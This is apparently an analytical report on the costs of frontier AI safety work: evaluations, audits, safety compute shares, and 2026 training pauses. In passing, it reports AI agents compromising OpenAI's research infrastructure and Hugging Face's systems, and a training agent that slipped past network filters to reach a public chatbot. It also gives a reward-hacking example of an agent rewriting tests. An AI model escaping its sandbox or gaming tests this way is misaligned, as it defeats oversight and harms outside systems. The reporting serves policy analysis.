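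Reviews of a developer's written safety arguments can take longer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took a small team from March 6 to April 27, 2026. The team used unpublished documents and could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel. If three people worked on it full time, their labour cost about $130,000 at the same rate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show this and relied heavily on evidence from elsewhere.

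A quicker review came in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They expect different terms for future work, following an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators.

METR had much deeper access for its November work, which seems to have mattered. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

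Giving an assessor deep access is commercially risky for a developer, because the material the assessor needs may be very valuable to competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction lowers that risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the assessor's reasoning.

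When METR assesses a model without payment, the developer still provides compute and staff time, and METR's donors cover the rest of the cost. Taxpayers also fund some outside testing. In 2023, Britain committed an initial £100 million to launch the body that became its AI Security Institute. That is far more than any single item priced so far, but it also covers research and advice to government, so it is not a price per model.

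### The December 2026 deadline for outside auditors

Paid audits may soon become normal. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

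By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

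None of the five commitments includes a budget or fee. The price will depend mostly on scope, and a company could meet the December deadline with either a small contract or a very large one. At an assumed $500 an hour, two people reading policies for four weeks would cost $160,000, while twenty people inspecting training runs, monitoring logs and test results for twelve weeks would cost $4.8 million. The auditors are due to start a month before the companies must have their minimum standards in place, so most of the spending will probably fall in 2027.

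### An estimate for one major release

The prices above are enough for a rough estimate, though many of the quantities are guesses. The middle case assumes 50 staff spend eight weeks designing tests, analysing results and writing the system card. The low case assumes 25 people for four weeks, and the high case 150 people for twelve.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Sourced inputs | Assumed inputs |
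|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test runs | 1.0 | 6.9 | 33.5 | 212 benchmarks; token prices | Test sizes as above; 10%, 25% or 75% agent tests; 1, 3 or 5 model versions |
| New tests | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.5 | Prices of the two biology question sets | One cheap set, one expensive set or five expensive sets |
| Human baselines | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | $150 an hour | None, 2,400 or 12,000 hours |
| Red teaming and bounties | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 | $150 an hour; 3,000 hours in the middle case | 2,000 or 20,000 hours in the other cases; bounties of zero, $50,000 or $1 million |
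| Human trials | 0 | 0.5 | 6.2 | $1.9 million per trial | None, a share of two trials a year, or one trial with 500 people |
| Staff | 0.6 | 4.8 | 36.0 | $150 an hour in the low case | $300 or $500 an hour in the other cases; all staff numbers |
| Outside assessment | 0 | 0.4 | 4.8 | METR's unpaid terms in the low case | 800 or 9,600 hours at $500 an hour |
| **Total** | **2.3** | **16.4** | **100.8** | | |

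*Millions of dollars. The $150 rate is for AI researchers; applying it to other workers is a further assumption.*

Anthropic does not publish the cost of developing a single model, so this figure is also an estimate. METR published summaries for four Anthropic releases between June 9 and November 9, 2026, about 51 days apart. Anthropic's R&D expense in the first half of the year was $9.74 billion, or about $2.7 billion every 51 days. On that basis, the assessment would cost 0.09% of development in the low case, 0.6% in the middle case and 3.7% in the high case.

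If the final training run accounts for a tenth of the $2.7 billion, close to its share of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, it costs about $270 million. The middle estimate is about 6% of that cost, and the high estimate is 37%.

Test runs and staff make up about 70% of the middle estimate, and both depend heavily on assumptions. Pricing the test runs at Anthropic's own serving cost instead of list price would cut the total from $16.4 million to about $10.5 million. A developer could replace most of the guesses with data from its timesheets and compute logs. The estimate excludes the cost of any delay to the release and of any extra evaluations that EU law requires. It includes the full cost of work that serves more than one purpose.

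### What pushes the cost up or down

Longer tasks push up the cost of agent tests fastest. By the formula above, an agent that takes 200 steps instead of 100 reads four times as many tokens, and the price of an attempt rises from about $42 to $165. The cost of a human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task, but each hour of a person's time costs much more.

Developers also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need to develop additional hard tasks to set one by capability testing alone.

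A developer can avoid that expense by accepting weaker evidence. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy by early 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If each employee spent an hour on it, the survey would have cost about $2,400 in staff time. METR's spring review found that the lowest probability employees could choose for the key question was "<50%", an answer that cannot show that a risk is very low. Lower spending on evaluation can therefore mean that a developer is learning less.

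Frequent releases multiply the costs that recur with each model. At one release every 51 days, the middle estimate is about $118 million a year. Assessors also have little time between models. The observations on Mythos 5.2 in METR (2026) date from September 23, one day after METR published its summary for Opus 5.5.

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of evaluation. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task, and it has since lowered the price per token. But if the cost per token halved while the number of steps doubled, an attempt would still cost about twice as much as before.

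Automation reduces the need for human testers. OpenAI used automated attackers on its GPT-6 Astra model and reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, but it also kept external testers. If agents costing $4 an hour, like those of Chen and colleagues, replaced all 3,000 hours of human red teaming in the middle estimate, hour for hour, the developer would save about $440,000, or less than 3% of the total.

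## How much compute and staff developers give to safety

A total for a developer's safety work has to include research as well as filters, monitors and release tests. The best public figure for research comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic released the estimate on September 17 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

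Anthropic was the first developer to publish such numbers, according to 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. 吕 expects the disclosure to put pressure on competitors such as OpenAI, because a company that stays silent may now seem to be hiding something.

### What the 6% includes

The 6% is a share of the compute Anthropic uses to develop AI, which excludes compute used to serve customers. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out the compute used to run safety classifiers and to do work that improves both safety and capability. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute does not directly measure overall effort.

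A second figure in the disclosure supports that point. Safety made up about 12% of the R&D driven by AI, twice the share in the first figure. Large training runs probably account for much of the difference, since they use a lot of compute and serve mainly to make models more capable.

One week is too small a sample to be reliable because research compute use varies sharply over time. Suppose R&D normally uses 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety. If a training run that used 40 units ends and those chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises to 10%. If a new run adds 40 units instead, the share falls to 4.3%, even though the safety teams do the same amount of work in each case. Anthropic also chose which week to report, and no outsider has verified the figure, though the company plans to give independent evaluators access to check such metrics.

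Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what safety compute costs. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026, minus the cost of serving paying customers, left at most $6.5 billion for R&D. If safety got 6% of that throughout the period, its compute would have cost at most $390 million, or 2.4% of revenue.

### Safety staff

Compute shares also leave out staff costs, which may be the larger part of safety spending. Suppose staff account for 40% of a developer's R&D costs and compute for the other 60%. If 15% of the staff and 6% of the compute go to safety, then safety takes 9.6% of the R&D budget. The 15% is invented, because good staff figures are scarce.

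The best-known count dates from August 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on governance, told Fortune that departures had cut the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI then employed well over a thousand people. His count covered only long-term safety, not abuse, security or everyday harmful requests. A total for all safety staff would have been higher, and would have depended on whether engineers who build filters were counted as safety or product staff.

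Automation makes headcount a weaker measure of safety effort each year. According to 吕, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so most serious reached a human reviewer. If each review took two hours, three people could handle them all. Nearly all the cost of monitoring those agents is therefore compute.

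### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. (This has nothing to do with the 20% overhead of its 2026 monitoring system.)

OpenAI's pledge applied to the compute it had secured "to date" in 2023, so keeping it exactly would still have given safety a shrinking share of the company's compute as it bought more chips. If its compute doubled every year, the pledged amount would equal 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. If it doubled every six months, the pace at which Anthropic's compute spending grew from mid-2025 to mid-2026, the share would fall to 1.25% after two years.

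OpenAI does not seem to have kept even this promise. It disbanded the team doing the work in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had published no schedule or audit for the pledge, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall earlier.

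OpenAI's pledge and Anthropic's 6% are not comparable either. OpenAI promised part of a fixed stock of compute to one research programme, while Anthropic measured all its purely safety research as a share of one week's R&D.

### Deciding what counts as safety work

The share of compute and staff that developers give to safety is hard to measure because some safety work is also ordinary product development. One example is training against reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead. Training that stops this is safety work because an agent that cheats on tests may also deceive the people overseeing it. It is also product development because customers want code that works.

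Under Anthropic's rule, this training would fall outside the 6% if it improved both safety and capability. A test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon is easier to classify, because customers gain nothing from it directly. Data filtering is harder to classify, because engineers do it mostly to make models better but may use the same software to remove instructions for making weapons.

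The rule for classifying mixed work could easily change the reported safety share more than a real change in effort would. If mixed work used a hypothetical 10% of R&D compute, Anthropic's safety share would be 6% under its own rule and 16% under a rule that counted all mixed work as safety.

Two proposals published on November 17, 2026 try to define capability research. Both are meant to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into it, so they focus mainly on preventing companies from disguising it as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability work. They reject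 it because they think companies should be free to spend the remaining compute on safety, and because public access to models spreads power and information. But they would rather count a harmless project as capability work than let a disguised one through, and they would ignore activities that use little compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, training against reward hacking would almost certainly count as capability work.

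This strictness suits a speed limit but is less suitable for judging how much a company cares about safety, since a developer that put all its effort into making agents honest and reliable could report a safety share near zero. A limit based on it could also discourage that work, because every hour would count against the allowance for capability research.

### Publishing audited shares

Compute is a natural thing to audit. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, in a passage quoted by Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Dean and Larsen propose a four-step process:

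1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the owner, the hardware, the time and the code or data involved.
2. It converts the different chips to a common unit, then uses AI and human reviewers to label each job as capability work or not.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects drawn at random from those it labelled as non-capability work.
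4. An outside auditor verifies the result.

They want companies to publish first through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later through a channel with real legal liability, such as financial filings. Fortnightly reports would also show whether a week like Anthropic's was typical.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, illustrates a company's compute shares before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

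| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

*Illustrative shares, not data from a company. The small remainder is customer traffic that feeds back into training.*

Non-capability research rises from 4 of the 68 points spent on R&D (5.9%, close to Anthropic's figure) to 11 of 30 (37%). Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, so the company would have more to sell in the short run, but its next model would be delayed. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself) by a year.

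The audit might not be precise enough to check safety spending. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the error is larger than the 4% of compute that goes to non-capability research in their first example. An auditor could then confirm that capability research had fallen from 64% to 19%, but not that safety research had doubled from 4% to 8%.

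### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a developer has a fixed stock of chips, it can only give more compute to safety by taking it from customers or capability research. Gan models this choice for one company whose regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Safety therefore gets 9% of R&D compute (capability and safety research combined), a larger share than Anthropic reported.

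If customers give up the compute, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. In the main example, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so customers lose

1 − √(35.2/45) ≈ 11.5%

of the value they would have received over the 18 months before AI outperforms top experts, which is where the model's frontier ends.

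If the compute comes from capability research instead, every later model is delayed. Each percentage point pushes the endpoint back by 0.11 months, or a little over three days. Customers keep their share of the chips but wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

The last of these effects decides which source is cheaper. Gan calls the proportional jump in service at the endpoint the finishing premium. If customers have a share *i* of the compute just before the endpoint and *i*ᶜ just after it, the premium is

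√(*i*ᶜ/*i*) − 1.

With *i* at 35.2%, research is the cheaper source of compute when the premium is below 34%, or equivalently when *i*ᶜ is below 63.5%. If customers can use all the freed chips, *i*ᶜ is 95% and the premium is 64%, so delay is expensive and customers should give up the compute. If they can use none of the chips, *i*ᶜ is 45% and the premium is 13%, so the compute should come from research.

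| Source of the extra safety compute | Risk removed if customers can use all freed chips | Risk removed if they can use none |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

*Reduction in cumulative hazard per unit of lost service, in Gan's own index.*

The answer also depends on how much compute already goes to research. A company with a large research share slows down less when it gives up one percentage point. By Gan's calculation, once that share passes 64%, the company loses less by taking compute from research, however many freed chips customers could use.

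Gan then applies the 64% cutoff to Anthropic's accounts. Paying customers used at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to other uses. Because this is above the cutoff, he concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research. The margin is smaller than it appears, because the 73% also includes free users, internal use and existing safety research. Safety research alone could account for about four of the nine points between 64% and 73%. If free users and non-research internal use took more than the other five points, capability research's share would be below the cutoff, and the answer would again depend on what customers can do with freed chips. The shares also change quickly, and the same calculation for 2025 gives 62%, just under the cutoff.

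Larger transfers also favor taking compute from research rather than from customers, because each further percentage point is worth more to customers as they keep less. Once customers have lost about 30% of the value of their service, taking compute from research gives up less value, even if customers could later use every freed chip.

Gan's model has no prices, so "cheaper" means that customers lose less service, and a company might rank the options differently. Anthropic takes in several times what it spends on serving customers, so it has a strong financial reason to protect that traffic. A company that fears being overtaken has an equally strong reason to protect its research. The model accounts for rivals only by capping any delay at 12 months.

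### What depends on the assumed risk

Gan also reports how much the extra safety compute lowers the probability of catastrophe, which he defines as humans losing control of AI. His figures are based on judgment rather than measurement. He takes a 75% probability at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Larsen and Dean's proposal. He also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that probability to 40%, and uses that assumption to set how productive safety research is.

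With those inputs, raising safety to a constant 14.8% of compute lowers the probability from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the same budget early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows and customers lose less while models are still weak. That plan gives safety more than a third of all compute at first and returns to 5% halfway through. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

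Changing the starting probability does not affect which source of compute is cheaper. Someone who thinks 75% is absurd can still use the funding rule, but only if they accept that safety research works fairly well. If it were a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, the cutoff for *i*ᶜ would fall from 63.5% to 38.2%, and customers should give up the compute even if they could use none of the freed chips. Returns to compute are modest even in the main case. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of compute, so nearly tripling safety's share produces only about 36% more learning per month.

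The result also depends heavily on how fast the value of service is assumed to grow with compute. If it grows with the fourth root of compute, the compute should always come from research, and if it grows with the three-quarter power, it should come from customers. Gan cites short-run estimates of demand for AI models that support taking it from research, but he notes that long-run demand may behave differently.

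Classification also matters in Gan's model. Gan considers a regulator that must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. The regulator's worst mistake raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points if customers can use all the freed chips. Knowing in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that increase, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

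### The cost of a much larger share

Several proposed shares are far higher than 6%. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers spend at least a third of their AI R&D money on making the technology safe and its use ethical. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks for a quarter of compute once models reach 205 points on an index of capability, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25% on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which has no clear bearing on how much compute AI safety research can use. IFP proposes no specific share, but would have companies shift resources to safety research or to wider use of AI if automated research crossed a risk threshold.

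The formula for turning lost compute into lost time gives the delay for each of these shares. The table assumes that a developer starts with 6% of its R&D compute in safety, takes all the extra safety compute from capability research and gets no capability benefit from it.

| New safety share of R&D compute | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 days | 12 days | 23 days |
| 20% | 14 days | 28 days | 54 days |
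| 25% | 20 days | 39 days | 74 days |
| 33.3% | 30 days | 58 days | 106 days |

*Days of progress lost per year compared with staying at 6%, with total compute fixed.*

Anthropic would therefore lose about 12 days a year in the middle case if it doubled its reported 6% share, and about two months if it raised the share to a third. A third of its R&D expense for the first half of 2026 would be $3.2 billion, or 20% of revenue. Some of that would not be new spending, because the company already pays for safety staff and mixed work that the 6% omits.

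A developer could hardly take enough compute from customers to raise safety to a third of R&D compute without cutting capability research. If it had 94 units in capability research and 6 in safety, it would need 41 more units for safety. If R&D were 73% of Anthropic's compute, those 41 units would be 30% of its total compute, more than all its paying customers used. If R&D were 60%, they would be 25%, and taking them would leave paying customers almost nothing.

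Developers can more easily raise safety's share of compute when they are adding new chips. If a developer's R&D compute doubled from 100 to 200 units and safety's share rose from 6% to a third, compute for capability research would still grow from 94 units to 133. A rival that doubled its compute and kept safety at 6% would have 188 units for capability research.

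## What pauses and delayed releases cost

Moving compute to safety slows a developer gradually, but halting a training run or holding back a finished model can set it back by weeks at once. OpenAI halted a training run and held back a finished model in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no figure.

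A delay leaves a developer's chips idle or doing less useful work, postpones revenue from the new model, and lets rivals catch up.

### Idle or less useful hardware

A developer usually pays for its chips whether or not a paused project is using them. Researchers can move many of the chips to other projects, but those projects may be worth less. The loss is

hardware loss = H × D × (1 − r·v) + W.

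H is the daily cost of the hardware the paused work was using, and D is the length of the pause in days. The share of that hardware that moves to other work is r, and v is the value of the new work relative to the old. W is the cost of work the developer throws away, such as a training run it has to restart. If no work is thrown away, the loss is zero when every chip moves to an equally valuable project and H × D when every chip stands idle.

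OpenAI has published the approximate length of its pauses and a figure close to r for one week. Outsiders have to estimate H from company accounts. Even OpenAI would have to use judgment to estimate v, because nobody knows in advance what an experiment will be worth.

### Postponed revenue

The profit a developer loses by releasing a model late is

postponed profit = ΔR × m × D.

Here D is the release delay in days, ΔR is the extra daily revenue the model brings once customers have adopted it, beyond what they would have paid for the older models, and m is the share of that revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Slow adoption doesn't change the result much, because a late release shifts the whole adoption curve and the developer loses D days of revenue at the level the curve eventually reaches. Much of this revenue is lost for good, since a customer who subscribes two weeks late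 doesn't pay for the two weeks missed.

Anthropic's accounts imply that m is about 85%. ΔR is not public and is easy to overestimate. Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as 2.5 times more expensive per token but much cheaper per task. A customer who gave Astra the same tasks as before would therefore pay less, so OpenAI would gain revenue only if customers brought it more work.

A company also loses less by delaying a model if it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. Eight days after Astra's release, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was straining its compute, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

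### Lost lead over rivals

The lead a developer loses over a particular rival is

lead lost = S × (1 − k).

S is the number of days the developer falls behind its own schedule, and k is the fraction of that setback the rival shares. k is 0 for a rival that works independently and never pauses, and higher for one that learns by copying the developer's released models, because a late release delays the copier too.

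S can be much smaller than the length of the pause. If a pause removes a fraction f of useful research compute for D days, Gan's assumption about research speed gives

S = D × [1 − (1 − f)^ε].

But if the next model requires the paused run, S may equal D, no matter how busy the other chips are. Release dates and benchmark scores give a rough public measure of the lead. S and k are much harder to observe, and there is no standard method for converting a lost day of lead into dollars.

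### OpenAI's pauses from July to October 2026

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some projects soon resumed under the new controls, while others waited until engineers moved them to more secure systems. The company gave priority to moving safety and alignment projects.

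OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions on August 7. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

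OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a large paused run, evidently the same one, restarted on August 28. If the hold began with the July 20 restrictions, it lasted 39 days. The larger runs OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra, so much of that delay will affect later models. Astra itself went on sale on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

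OpenAI stopped again less than three weeks later, after an agent in training found a gap in the company's network filters on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it first stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the wider pause only on September 25, so that pause may have been shorter.

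The September pause did not interrupt sales, because ChatGPT and the API kept running, but it did waste some earlier work. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not restart the run in which the agent escaped and will begin a new one with more alignment measures. W should include the compute spent on the abandoned run, minus the remaining value of its results.

Before lifting the restrictions, OpenAI also had to rebuild its training environment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened security and barred internet access. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, a test that OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls high-compute red teaming. OpenAI was therefore probably using some of its hardware for safety work while it could not use that hardware for ordinary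 training.

Together, the hold on the largest run and the September pause stopped some of OpenAI's most advanced training for up to 50 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1. The company expects to pause again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Staff could write much of this during an earlier stage of training without delaying the run, but the run has to wait if they can finish the documentation only after seeing the results.

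*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". If he is right, delay will become a larger part of the cost of assurance, because developers can't always gain that confidence by buying more chips.

### Where the compute went

By OpenAI's measurements, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August 7 restrictions. The number of these chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

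These percentages also reveal how the chips were divided. Let A be the number working on Astra-class models before the restrictions and O the number working on other models. Then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so O was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the restrictions and about a tenth afterwards. Total use fell by only about 2%.

So most of the hardware stayed in use. But 85% may be too high an estimate of r, the share of Astra's chips that moved to other work. OpenAI had been restoring projects that it stopped in July, which could explain some of the 17.2% rise. Total use might have grown without the new restrictions. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution and that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute, but this doesn't show that the restrictions caused the whole rise.

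The further 59.2% drop in Astra-class use was also measured from an unusual starting point. Use had already been disrupted, and most of the Astra compute between July 20 and August 6 had gone to testing the new safety and security measures. The drop could have been larger if measured from an ordinary week in early July.

The figures don't measure v, the value of the redirected work. Researchers had assigned those chips to Astra when they had more options, so they presumably expected more value from Astra than from the alternatives. The difference may be small if many good experiments were waiting for chips, but it would grow in a longer pause as researchers finished the best ones.

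The figures also don't measure the cost of delaying Astra, since a chip running an experiment on another model does not help finish Astra's training or safety tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly by the pause and partly by extra safety work. The release came 45 days after the July 20 restrictions, so the restrictions delayed it by at most about six and a half weeks.

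The Next Web draws a less favorable lesson from the same data: restricting one model lets compute move elsewhere within the company. This makes a pause cheaper for the developer but less effective at slowing AI progress overall. If a restriction is meant only to keep Astra inside secure systems, moving the chips to less dangerous models is a good result.

The effect on OpenAI's lead depends on what Anthropic did at the same time. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That suggests k was near zero for the first pause. By late September, however, 北京商报 was reporting that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own security incidents. At $150 an hour, 150 engineers cost about $900,000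 a week, and moving them delays the products they would otherwise have built.

A delay of a few weeks can change which rival model customers compare a new release with. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, two days before Astra went on sale. If OpenAI had released Astra in early August, customers would have compared it with the older Fable 5.

OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company was arguing for shared limits that would keep cautious developers from falling behind, so it had a reason to emphasize the competitive harm. The claim is still plausible, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the pause set the company back by days or weeks.

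### Releasing a model to only some customers

A developer can also finish a model and sell it to only a few customers. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos to vetted partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its stated aims were to reduce misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give defenders time to adapt (Kuśmierz, 2026, *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*).

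The cost of this kind of restriction is

(R_open − R_limited) × m × D,

where R_open is the extra daily revenue from a general release, R_limited is the extra daily revenue from the approved customers, and D is how long the restriction lasts. Anthropic can observe R_limited. It can only estimate R_open, because the general release did not happen.

When chips are scarce, restricting a model loses less revenue because the developer can use the chips to meet demand for its other models. Suppose a dollar of compute would earn $8 serving Mythos to the public but earns $7 serving older models. The restriction then costs $1 in revenue per dollar of compute. (Both figures are invented, though $7 is close to Anthropic's average.) Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so the loss per chip could be small even if public demand for Mythos was high.

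Part of the restriction might also have made commercial sense, since a company that cared only about profit might have opened an expensive model to its largest customers first. Kuśmierz notes that developers previously limited access to their most advanced models mainly for commercial reasons, offering them as premium products to paying users or strategic clients.

The restriction kept the underlying technology from the public only briefly. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, evidently Fable 5, and its head of product management called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After that, the cost came mostly from the limits on the public version, which passed some requests to an older model.

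OpenAI restricted Astra more narrowly. It sold the model to customers in September but at first gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. OpenAI gave up some sales to security professionals but could still sell the model to other customers.

The safeguards still inconvenienced other customers, and OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Stopping an agent after several hours can disrupt a customer's work far more than refusing a single question, but the two would count equally in a tally of refusals.

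### How long developers test before release

Testing delays a release only if it finishes after everything else the release needs. If safety tests take eight weeks and product work takes six, and both start together, the delay is two weeks. The length of a testing period is therefore an upper limit on the delay it causes.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to test its reasoning model o3.

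| Model | Year of release | Reported period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 6 months | Testers' access before release |
| o3 | 2025 | Less than 1 week | Access for some testers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 10 business days | METR's access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 27 days | From OpenAI's warning about critical cyber capability to release |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 2026 | More than 5 weeks | From the date of METR's observations to release |

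These figures don't show a clear trend because they measure different things. METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 were only one part of Anthropic's testing, and OpenAI had begun evaluating Astra before it issued its warning. GPT-4's six months included improving the model as well as testing it. Still, every 2026 period in the table is much shorter than six months. Automated tests explain some of the change, since they can do in hours what once took people weeks. Competition may also explain some of it.

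A developer that shortens testing may lose more time than it saves if it misses a serious problem and has to stop later. OpenAI's July pause began after agents had caused harm, and projects waited while engineers repaired the research systems. Building the same protections earlier, alongside normal research, would probably have caused less delay.

### The price of a two-week delay

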